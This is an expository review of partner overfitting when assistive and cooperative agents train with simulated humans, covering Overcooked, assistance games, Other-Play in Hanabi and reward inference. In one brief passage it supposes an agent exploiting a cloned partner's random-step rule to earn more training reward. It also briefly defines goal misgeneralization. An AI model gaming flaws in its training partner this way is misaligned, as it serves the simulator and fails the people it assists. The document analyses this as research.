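# Overfitting to simulated human partners when training cooperative and assistive agents

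## Why does training an assistant need a simulated human?

Most agents built to work with people train with simulated partners, which are programs that take the human's place. Real people are too slow and too expensive for the number of attempts that learning takes. But an agent can come to depend on habits that only its simulated partner has and then work badly with a person, a failure called partner overfitting.

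In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for a shared 20 points. They trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself, and these pairs scored very well. One of the kitchens is a ring, so two cooks walking in opposite directions block each other. For any given part of the task, the self-play agents usually moved as if all traffic went in one direction. Copies share this rule but people don't, so agent and person often collided, and kept colliding until the person gave way. This observation comes from watching games, without counting collisions. A later paper, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), reports collisions per delivery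 for 40 people playing with agents in Overcooked.

Going clockwise round the ring is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if both partners follow it. Conventions can be much stranger. Carroll and colleagues recount how agents trained together in the cooperative card game Hanabi came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which no person would understand at once. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), a Hanabi benchmark, treats rigid conventions as a safety risk where people cannot adapt to them. A person also creates situations that a copy never would, such as a standoff in a corridor. This difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift. Zero-shot coordination means coping with both unfamiliar conventions and distribution shift from the first meeting,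 without practising together.

### The assistance game

In Overcooked, both cooks know what counts as success, but an assistant often has to find that out. The standard model of this problem is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a reward that only the human knows at the start. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied a version with a hidden goal, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a full player in the game.

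The game has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A^H$ for the human, a set of actions $A^R$ for the assistant (R for "robot"), and a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. An initial state and a parameter $\theta$ are drawn at random at the start, and $\theta$ then stays fixed. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The next state is then drawn with a probability that depends on the current state and both actions. In the Minecraft building game in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), for example, the state records the blocks and the players' positions, and $\theta$ is the house the human wants. The players gain a point for each block they correctly place or remove, and lose a point for each incorrect one.

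A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy $\pi_H$ gives a probability for each action, depending on the state and $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ cannot use $\theta$, so it works from the whole history of states and actions, because what the person has done so far is evidence of what the person wants. Together the two policies have a joint expected return:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

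Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, so $J$ is the average total reward over $T$ steps, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Because $J$ depends on two policies, an assistant can only be scored together with a partner.

### Why the best policy depends on the person

An agent's best action depends on what the person does, partly because the two have to divide the work. Carroll and colleagues describe a kitchen in which the person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. The most efficient plan is for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup. But if the person is plainly going for a plate, the agent should fetch the onion instead. If it keeps to the efficient plan, it also goes for a plate, and nobody fetches the onion.

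When the goal is hidden, the assistant must also interpret what the person does, and the same action can call for different help depending on how the person chooses actions. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Suppose the person makes two staples when $\theta$ is below one third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. After seeing two staples, the robot should expect $\theta$ to be one sixth on average and make 90 staples, worth 75 on average, against 50 for the even split. Another person might make two staples whatever $\theta$ is, perhaps because the staple machine is nearer. The two staples are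 then no evidence about $\theta$, so its average stays at one half and the robot should make the even split, which is still worth 50, while 90 of either kind would be worth 45 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human's and the assistant's policies can in principle be computed together, by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the human learns $\theta$. But they add that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". The newest theory has not removed this difficulty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning rules for a human and an assistant who play repeatedly. In the long run, the two earn at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless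 a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. But the guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning rule too, and a developer can install only the assistant's.

### Turning two players into one

So developers usually fix a human policy and search for the best response to it, the assistant policy that earns the most with that particular partner. Once $\pi_H$ is fixed, the human stops being a second decision-maker and becomes part of how the world reacts. From the assistant's side, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after its own action $a^R$ is

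$$P(s' \mid s, a^R, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

where $p$ is the game's own rule for the next state. The sum runs over everything the human might do, weighted by how likely the fixed policy is to do it. What remains is a problem for one agent, with one thing hidden from it, namely $\theta$. The technical name is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the proof for assistance games to Shah and colleagues (2020), and Fern and colleagues had already described their hidden-goal version in this way: the assistant starts in one of several copies of the same world, one for each goal, without knowing which, and the person's actions are its clues.

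This helps a lot because any single-agent learning algorithm can now be used. Carroll and colleagues did the same in Overcooked. They built a model of human play into the game's dynamics and ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the result.

A fixed human policy cannot represent a person who adjusts to the assistant, and people have reason to adjust. Suppose the robot's policy is the best response to someone who always makes two of whichever item they like better, and makes one of each only if they are exactly indifferent. A person with $\theta = 0.49$ likes staples slightly more, so two staples are worth 1.02 to them and one of each is worth 1. But if they make two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If they make one of each, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. A person who understands the robot will therefore make one of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game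 to prove that the human's best reply to such a robot can differ from the behaviour the robot was designed for. A human model that was exact before the assistant arrived may therefore be wrong afterwards.

### Who plays the human

Mathematically, a real person could supply the human's actions, but training requires too many of them. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps in total. They recorded real people playing only 18 games, with five players. To choose the settings for one of the assistants they compared it with, they tried 540 combinations for 100 games each, or 54,000 games. In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues had about 18,000 steps of human play per kitchen, while some of their agents trained for 5 to 11 million steps. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners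 for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, still object that live human feedback and large behavioural datasets are expensive. Outside games, safety is also a concern, because an agent early in training acts more or less at random and could injure someone sharing a workshop or a road with it.

The easiest substitute for a human partner to obtain is a copy of the agent. This method, called self-play, needs no human data, and the partner improves along with the agent. A common variant trains a small population of agents with one another, so that each encounters more than one style of play. None of these partners is trained to imitate people, so any resemblance to human behaviour is coincidental.

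A developer can instead assume that people pursue their goals efficiently, and use a planner or a trained program that maximises the reward. Unlike a copy of the assistant, such a partner can know $\theta$ and act on it, so it leaves the clues a purposeful person would leave. But people can be less efficient than this assumes. Laidlaw and colleagues built two such reward-maximising players, and both finished houses much faster than people did and predicted people's actions poorly.

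The remaining source is data. Behaviour cloning trains a model on recorded games to predict the action a person took in each situation. A simulated partner built to predict or imitate people in this way is a human model, and so is a planner meant to stand in for human behaviour. Some partners combine the two methods, such as a planner that starts from a cloned model's predictions. For chat assistants, the equivalent is a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation.

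### Measuring the failure

With $J$ in hand, partner overfitting has a simple measure. Take the trained assistant's return with its training partner and subtract its return with real people:

$$J(\pi_{\text{sim}}, \pi_R) - J(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_R)$$

A large gap between the assistant's training score and its score with real people is a warning, but it combines two losses. Some people are slower than the simulated partner, or give fewer clues about what they want, and every assistant would score lower with them. Separating the two losses requires knowing the return that the best response to those same people would earn. The drop from the training score to that return is due to the people themselves, and only the remaining drop to the assistant's actual score is due to training with the wrong partner.

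In the paperclip example without discounting, a robot trained with the person whose choices follow the thirds earns an average of 68.1 together with that person. When the same robot is paired with the person who always makes two staples, they earn 46, a gap of 22.1. Even the best possible robot for the second person would earn only 51, so 17.1 points of the gap arise because that person's choices don't reveal what they want, and the other 5 come from overfitting.

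Carroll and colleagues also separated the effect of a weaker partner from the effect of a badly fitted assistant. They trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the partner used in the test. It scored lower than self-play agents did when paired with each other, so a weaker partner does lower the score. The self-play agents scored far lower still with that same partner, and the partner's weakness cannot explain this further drop. Without such a reference agent, a low score could have either cause. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* attributes its lower scores with people to their varied experience of Overcooked, which may well be right, but the scores alone are not enough to establish it. The opposite error is also possible, because a badly fitted assistant can still score respectably with people who are more skilled than the model that replaced them.

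Tests with people are also expensive, so much of the evidence comes from tests with substitutes. In cross-play, researchers pair an agent with partners it did not train with, often agents from other training runs. A human proxy is a human model kept out of training and used in tests in place of people. Carroll and colleagues split the recorded games in half, then cloned a training partner from one half and a proxy from the other. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* offers human proxies for Hanabi as cheap, reproducible test partners. However, a proxy cloned from the same kind of data as the training partner probably resembles that partner more than a live player would. How well cross-play predicts results with people is also unsettled, and Simmons and colleagues have designed a human study to test this.

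These scores do not show what kind of failure caused the loss. The agent in the ring kitchen may be trying to deliver soup and getting in the way. The robot that makes 90 staples for someone who only happened to stand near the staple machine makes them without error, but the person does not want them. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. Whether either example qualifies depends on what goal the agent can be shown to pursue.

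## Why can the best policy for a simulated partner fail with a real person?

Programs trained by self-play have beaten expert human players at Go without training against people. But self-play also produced the Overcooked agents that collide with people. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, the human then moves left or right, and the game ends.

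In the competitive tree, the human tries to keep the agent's reward low, so the agent values each branch at the lower of its two outcomes. It goes right, where it expects 3 but gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. It can therefore count on at least 3 without knowing how well the human plays.

In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same reward, and the agent values each branch at the higher of its outcomes. It goes left because a good partner would then choose 8, but a partner who makes a mistake there leaves both players with 1, the worst outcome in the tree. The agent could plan for the worst reply here too, but it would then have to give up every plan that a partner could spoil, including most plans that need a partner.

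The human in this tree makes a mistake. An agent and a person can also fail together when neither does.

### Arbitrary conventions

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) use this game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* to show how self-play can fail. In self-play, two agents trained together settle on one of the 1-point levers, and chance decides which, since all nine are equally good in training. Agents from separate training runs therefore match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but agents learn to avoid it in self-play because it is worth slightly less.

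Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the quantity that training maximises. It uses the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Each agent trains with a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabelling:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, and $\phi$ is one of them, drawn with equal probability. If both players choose the third lever, the relabelling can move the partner's choice to any of the nine equivalent levers, so the plan is worth only one ninth. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so the relabelling leaves it in place and choosing it is still worth 0.9.

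Hu and colleagues then applied Other-Play to Hanabi, where players see each other's cards but not their own, give hints about colour or rank, and can score up to 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so during training each agent saw them in its own random order. Without Other-Play, twelve agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second". With Other-Play, agents averaged 23.93 with their training partners and 15.32 with one another. They could therefore give up many of their private conventions with almost no loss in score with their training partners.

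People did better with Other-Play too. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and tied in two. The method may not explain the whole difference, because Hu and colleagues downloaded the self-play agent but trained the Other-Play agent themselves with a modified set-up. Still, the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, more than twice its average with people.

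Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on symmetries the designer has supplied. One Other-Play agent still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that shuffling the colours doesn't change. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding a game's symmetries automatically is computationally hard.

People also bring their own conventions. The theory behind Other-Play assumes that the partner was trained to play with strangers and that the levers have no labels. A person facing a real row of levers might pull the one on the left and expect others to do the same. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study of Hanabi agents, describes an Other-Play agent as known for high scores with other programs and poor ratings from people. This suggests that an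 agent can be free of many private conventions and still be an unwelcome partner. It does not contradict the board game club's results, because ratings and scores measure different things.

### Errors that training seeks out

A human model can avoid such conventions by imitating what people do, but its predictions are only as good as its data. Carroll and colleagues cloned their human models from games between two people. An agent in training plays differently from those people, and its moves lead the model into situations that the recorded games don't contain. The model still acts in those situations, but nothing ensures that it acts as a person would. If its action happens to raise the reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the agent's behaviour that led to it. Carroll and colleagues warn that cloned models are "prone to distributional shift that reinforcement learning will exploit".

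The cloned cooks sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a cook take a random action after three steps in the same position. An agent could learn to stand in a cook's way and wait for the random step to clear the path, but people don't follow that rule. There is no report of an agent learning this trick, though it would earn more reward in training wherever it was the fastest way through.

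Errors in the human model cause problems even when they average out to zero, because training picks the policy with the highest simulated score. Suppose one policy earns 10 points with people and nine others earn 9, and each policy's simulated score is 1 point too high or too low, independently and with equal probability. If the best policy's score is too low, it gets 9 in training, and at least one of the others almost certainly gets 10. Training therefore picks a worse policy nearly half the time. Whichever policy it picks almost always scores a point higher in training than with people. Reinforcement learning searches through far more than ten policies, so it has many more chances to find one whose simulated score is too high.

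### What a nearly correct model guarantees

To check whether a small error in the human model can cause a large loss, suppose that after any history the assistant and its partner can reach, the probabilities that the person and the model give to any set of actions differ by at most $e$. The largest such difference is called the total variation distance. The person's and the model's random choices can then be paired so that both take the same action with probability at least $1-e$.

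Now imagine two games side by side, one with the person and one with the model. The assistant's policy and all other chance events are the same in both. The games stay identical until person and model first act differently, and each step adds at most $e$ to the probability that this has happened. By step $t$ the probability is at most $te$. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the expected rewards at step $t$ also differ by at most $te$. Adding up all $T$ steps, without discounting, gives

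$$\left|J(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_R) - J(\pi_{\text{model}}, \pi_R)\right| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} te = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2}$$

Carroll and colleagues' test games lasted 400 steps. With $T = 400$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 802, but no return can exceed 400, so the bound guarantees nothing even for a model that is 99 per cent right.

The calculation is somewhat loose, because $te$ overstates the probability that the games have diverged. The exact limit on that probability is $1-(1-e)^t$, which lowers the bound to about 303. Some games reach this bound. Suppose a tower earns one point for every step it stands, and a single slip brings it down for good. The model never slips, while a person slips on 1 per cent of steps. The return is 400 with the model and about 97 with the person.

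But if a slip loses only the point for that step, the person earns 396 points on average, and the same 1 per cent error reduces the score by 4 points instead of 303. The bound shows that good performance isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't predict failure. The actual loss depends largely on whether the players can recover from a surprise.

The condition on $e$ is also harder to meet than it looks. Developers usually measure a cloned model's accuracy on recorded human games, but the bound requires accuracy after every history the new assistant can produce. A model can be 99 per cent accurate on the recordings and much less accurate in the situations that arise when the assistant trains with it.

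### Misread signals

When the goal is hidden, the assistant also relies on the human model to interpret what people do. Suppose a person wants one of two tools, each equally likely, and the assistant can hand over only one. The right tool earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The assistant can also ask first, which always reveals the goal but reduces the reward by 0.1. In training, the simulated person turns towards the right tool 95 per cent of the time. Following this cue earns 0.95 on average and asking earns 0.90, so the assistant learns not to ask.

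Now suppose real people turn at random. The assistant still follows the cue and earns 0.50, while asking would still have earned 0.90. Of the 0.45 drop from training, 0.05 is due to the people giving no useful cue, and 0.40 is due to overfitting.

If half of the simulated people had turned at random, following the cue would have earned 0.725 in training, and the assistant would have learned to ask. A much smaller share is enough, since asking earns more than following the cue once more than one in nine people turn at random. However, people whose cue is reliable then get 0.90 instead of 0.95. Laidlaw and colleagues list as one advantage of assistance games that they reward an assistant for interacting with people to resolve its uncertainty. In this example, the reward for asking disappears once the simulated person's cue is reliable enough.

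People may also choose their actions to be understood. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal human, who only pursues the goal, with a pedagogic one, who also tries to show what the goal is. In the paper's example, a robot watches someone walk on the pavement beside a lawn and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal human walks on grass or pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the robot starts out considering both possibilities equally likely and assumes a literal human, it should put the probability that grass is allowed at one third. If it assumes a pedagogic human, it will put that probability at zero, which is far too confident if the person is literal and just happened to take the pavement.

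Milli and Dragan prove that this second kind of error is the worse one. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the robot that is the best response to them. Let $H_1$ be a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with $R_0$ as the literal human does, and $R_1$ the best response to $H_1$. In any game where human and robot share the return $J$, the four pairings rank as follows, from worst to best:

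$$J(H_0,R_1) \le J(H_0,R_0) \le J(H_1,R_0) \le J(H_1,R_1)$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own human, and the middle one holds because of how $H_1$ is defined. So a robot that wrongly assumes the human is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the human isn't.

Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on recorded demonstrations by 60 people, who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. The robots had to infer from the recordings which colours were safe. As the proof suggests, assuming that people were teaching when they were not did more harm than the reverse. The pedagogic robot did better than the literal one with simulated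 teachers, but no better with people who were trying to teach. This may be partly because people differ, since the pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, which was still above the literal robot's. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

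A model that predicted the teachers' actions better did not help the pedagogic robot either. Milli and Dragan construct an example in which better prediction even makes inference worse. In nine observations, one model matches the frequency of every signal exactly, but a less accurate model assigns more probability to the true goals. The example depends on the robot wrongly assuming that two goals are equally likely when one occurs twice as often, an error that the second model's inaccuracy happens to correct. It still shows that a human model's accuracy at predicting actions is not a safe measure of how well an assistant will understand people.

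The literal assumption can also cause failures, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows. In its example, two blocks are stacked, and the human and then the robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of one quarter. If the human puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises this probability only to two fifths, because someone who wanted B might have started there too. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top, the robot also completes B, so the human cannot get A with either move.

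The pedagogic robot takes a block at the side as a signal for A, because a person who wanted B and understood the robot would have started on top. It can build either shape for someone who signals this way, but it builds the wrong shape half the time for a literal human who wants B. If people want A in a quarter of cases, it builds the right shape for literal humans 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the literal robot. Milli and Dragan's ranking therefore holds here, but the literal robot gets its better average by never building A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their case with proofs and calculations, without human participants, and their main result assumes almost perfectly rational people.

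How much does a small mistake about human behaviour distort the inferred goal? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the distortion can be very large. For any task with continuous actions, any set of recorded actions and any human model, they construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They also prove a reassuring result for cases where the probability of each action varies smoothly with the reward, a condition known as strong log-concavity:

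$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred one. $D$ is the average KL divergence between the model and the human in the situations the human visits, and $c$ comes from the smoothness condition. A better model of the human gives a smaller bound on the error.

Hong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the second result. In one, ten people steered a spacecraft towards a landing pad, and many crashed early because they misjudged gravity. A model cloned from their flights stood in for the true human, and the task was to infer the pad's position. The error in the inferred position was smaller when the assumed model was closer to the clone. This is encouraging, but the clone was only a model of the ten pilots, and the task involved inferring just one number.

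Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure errors differently. Two reward functions can be numerically almost identical yet lead to opposite actions, for example if one gives 0.001 for a staple and −0.001 for a paperclip and the other reverses these values. Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies identically, and find that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also object that Hong and colleagues never establish whether the smoothness condition usually holds. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing how real people deviate from the human model, which data from ten pilots cannot establish. Hong and colleagues also warn that where their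 condition fails, the inference can be catastrophically wrong without anyone noticing.

### People who adapt

People who understand the assistant may stop behaving as the human model predicts, as in the paperclip example. Laidlaw and colleagues found that cloned models with a memory of the game predicted people better than models that used only the current state and the goal. The memory could capture how people adapt, but it could also just help the model identify a player's skill level.

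Methods for robots that influence people usually treat the interaction as a game in which the robot moves first and the person responds in a predictable way. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that this approach loses its effect over repeated interactions as people learn to anticipate the robot. Robots that deliberately made their actions harder to predict kept their influence better. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that, in online and in-person studies, existing methods worked for a handful of interactions and then failed, which it attributes to their fixed models of the human. An assistant has less reason to hide its intentions from the person it helps, but with a fixed model it is just as unprepared for a person who has learned its habits.

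Adaptation can also rescue a badly fitted assistant. In one Overcooked kitchen, self-play agents always carried soup by the same route, even when a person stood in the way, and people learned to step aside. Carroll and colleagues suspect that such learning made self-play agents look less bad with people than with a human proxy, which cannot learn. The agent trained with their cloned model could not learn to use people's ability to adapt, because the clone never adapts. In the example of the two tools, a person who notices that the assistant follows their turns could likewise start turning on purpose. If they get it right 95 per cent of the time, an assistant that never asks earns 0.95 again, although a test in the first few minutes, before the person had learned this, would give it 0.50.

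## What happened when agents trained by self-play were paired with people?

The main experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and their agents were small programs trained from scratch for a single game. Carroll and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment, using the game Overcooked. People scored lower with self-play agents than with an agent that had trained with a model that imitated human play, but the difference was smaller than in tests with a human proxy. The results from image guessing and Hanabi are harder to interpret.

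### The Overcooked test

A test game lasts 400 steps. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it, for example to put an onion in a pot. A three-onion soup, worth 20 points, takes 20 steps to cook. Each of the five kitchens is hard for a different reason.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Human games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide | 16 |
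| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must agree on how to get round a ring | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | A good plan, passing onions over the counter, is easy to miss | 15 |

Carroll and colleagues recorded these games between paid online workers and discarded games with very low scores. They trained five versions of the training clone on one half of the data and five versions of the test proxy on the other. They then chose one of each by hand, making sure that the proxy scored slightly higher than the clone, because they expected a real person to play better than an imitation. In the first three kitchens, most of these models scored about as well as an average person when paired with themselves. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they did much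 worse.

The comparison included two kinds of agent trained without human data. One kind trained by plain self-play. The other came from population-based training, in which three agents trained with one another. A copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, regularly replaced the worst.

Another agent was trained with the clone. In most kitchens, agents that started out with a competent clone let it do the cooking and never learned to play well. Carroll and colleagues therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. This wasn't necessary in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns no reward. The "gold standard" agent was trained the same way, but with the proxy itself instead of the clone.

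### Results with the proxy

Carroll and colleagues show the scores in bar charts without exact values, but the differences are clear. The population-trained agents, like the self-play agents, scored very well with agents trained the same way and far lower with the proxy. Both struggled to match even the clone, which the researchers also tested as an agent. The clone-trained agent did better than all of these and came closer to the gold standard.

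It still performed worse than the gold standard because the clone and the proxy behave differently. Both models came from the same group of players in the same kitchens, so even a small difference between human models reduced performance.

### Results with 60 people

For the human study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with only one kind of agent. Scores differed between the kinds of agent by more than chance would explain (analysis of variance, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some cases, people scored significantly higher with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people had scored together.

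The clone-trained agent led in three kitchens and was about level with the better of its rivals in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clones were poor models of people in those kitchens. They attribute its weaker result from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages to the training itself, which produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

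The overall result is also less secure than the p-values suggest. Many participants ignored the task and got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games for this and for technical faults: 15 with the clone-trained agent, 15 with the population-trained agent and 11 with the self-play agent. When the uncooperative games were included, the clone-trained agent's lead over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), while its lead over population training remained significant. The paper also reports p < .01 for the overall effect with these games included, but its F(2,250) = 4.10 corresponds to about p = .018. Excluding them makes sense for measuring teamwork, although an agent in real use will also meet people who test how it reacts.

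Another weakness is that the test counted each game as a separate observation, as its 224 degrees of freedom show, although the games came from only 60 people. Someone who is good at Overcooked tends to score well in every kitchen, so one person's games aren't fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The results for individual kitchens are even weaker evidence. A conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noted that the error bars were clearly apart in only two settings. Everyone also played the kitchens in the same order. This doesn't favour any of the three agents, because the order was the same for all of them, but it makes the kitchens hard to compare. A small lead in a late kitchen might be due to the layout, or to people having become better at working around a difficult partner.

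### The agents' habits

Carroll and colleagues also watched the games to see what went wrong. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, and the self-play agents used only the top one, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents kept to one direction of travel for each part of the task. The clone-trained agent was more flexible and had learned to lead in one job and follow in the other, which is more useful than always giving way. When carrying a plate to a finished soup, it took the shorter route even if a person was standing there. When carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the route the person had chosen.

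In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always took the same path to deliver a soup, moving right and then down. Going down first would have taken them around a person in the top right corner, but it required one more step. When an agent's partner was a copy of itself, the shorter path was reliably clear, so learning the detour had no benefit.

Carroll and colleagues call these informal observations speculation, but they also measured how well each agent's policy predicted what people did in the study. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted poorly, often giving almost no probability to the action a person took. The clone and the proxy predicted fairly well. A self-play agent is fitted to a partner that behaves like itself, so it had in effect trained with a bad model of people.

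### The planner that got stuck

Carroll and colleagues also tested planners, which calculate what to do instead of learning it. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, and then planned again based on what its partner had done. It scored higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with the proxy, largely because its plans were calculated for a partner that moved with perfect efficiency, and the proxy, like people, was much slower.

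Another planner used a model of its partner. It did much better when that model was the proxy's exact policy. When the model was the clone's policy, the planner and the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing, so planning with the wrong human model could be much worse than planning without one.

The loops arose because every player in these tests always took its most likely action, which kept the calculation manageable. Suppose the planner waits for its partner to step aside, because the clone would, but the proxy also waits. The situation is unchanged at the next step, so both wait again. A live person would probably get impatient and do something else, and a learned agent that sometimes acts at random can also break the deadlock. The result, which comes from only two kitchens, is therefore best treated as an extreme case of how much a modest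 error in a human model can hurt performance.

### Are people just weaker players?

The gold standard agent's score with the proxy showed that the proxy's weaker play explains only part of the self-play agents' drop. The human study had no gold standard because nobody can train an agent with the participants for millions of steps. But people from the same pool played with all three agents, so low skill among them would have lowered all three scores and cannot easily explain why the clone-trained agent scored highest.

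A self-play pair's score isn't always an upper limit. From one starting position in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, an agent paired with the human proxy, a model that imitates people, scored higher than two self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues think the proxy played its role better than a self-play agent because that role is hard to learn by reinforcement learning.

### Does any erratic partner help?

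Carroll and colleagues think it unlikely that the clone helps only by exposing the agent to more situations, rather than by resembling people. The clone is more random than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it does encounter situations that two self-play agents would never create. But they argue that population training should also make agents more robust, and population-trained agents failed much as the self-play agents did. Similarly, a planner can find a plan from any situation, but the one that assumed an ideal partner did badly with the proxy.

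I would expect these arguments to persuade only in part.

The population had only three agents, and training repeatedly replaced the worst with a copy of the best, so they probably shared many habits. The planner's results show that wrong expectations about a partner are enough to cause a large loss, but not how much of the self-play agents' loss came from such expectations and how much from unfamiliar situations.

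A direct test would use a training partner that makes as many mistakes as the clone, but not the ones people make. One candidate is a Boltzmann-rational partner, which *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes as the most common model of imperfectly rational people. It chooses each course of action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that course's return, so it usually chooses well and errs at random. If an agent trained with this partner did as well with people as the clone-trained agent, the human data would have added little. Carroll and colleagues accept that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They suggest training one agent for many kitchens, where a habit tied to one layout would help less.

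### Why the effect was smaller with people

Carroll and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to people adapting to the self-play agents, which the proxy cannot do. This explanation fits the games they watched, but they don't report a comparison of early and late play, which would test it.

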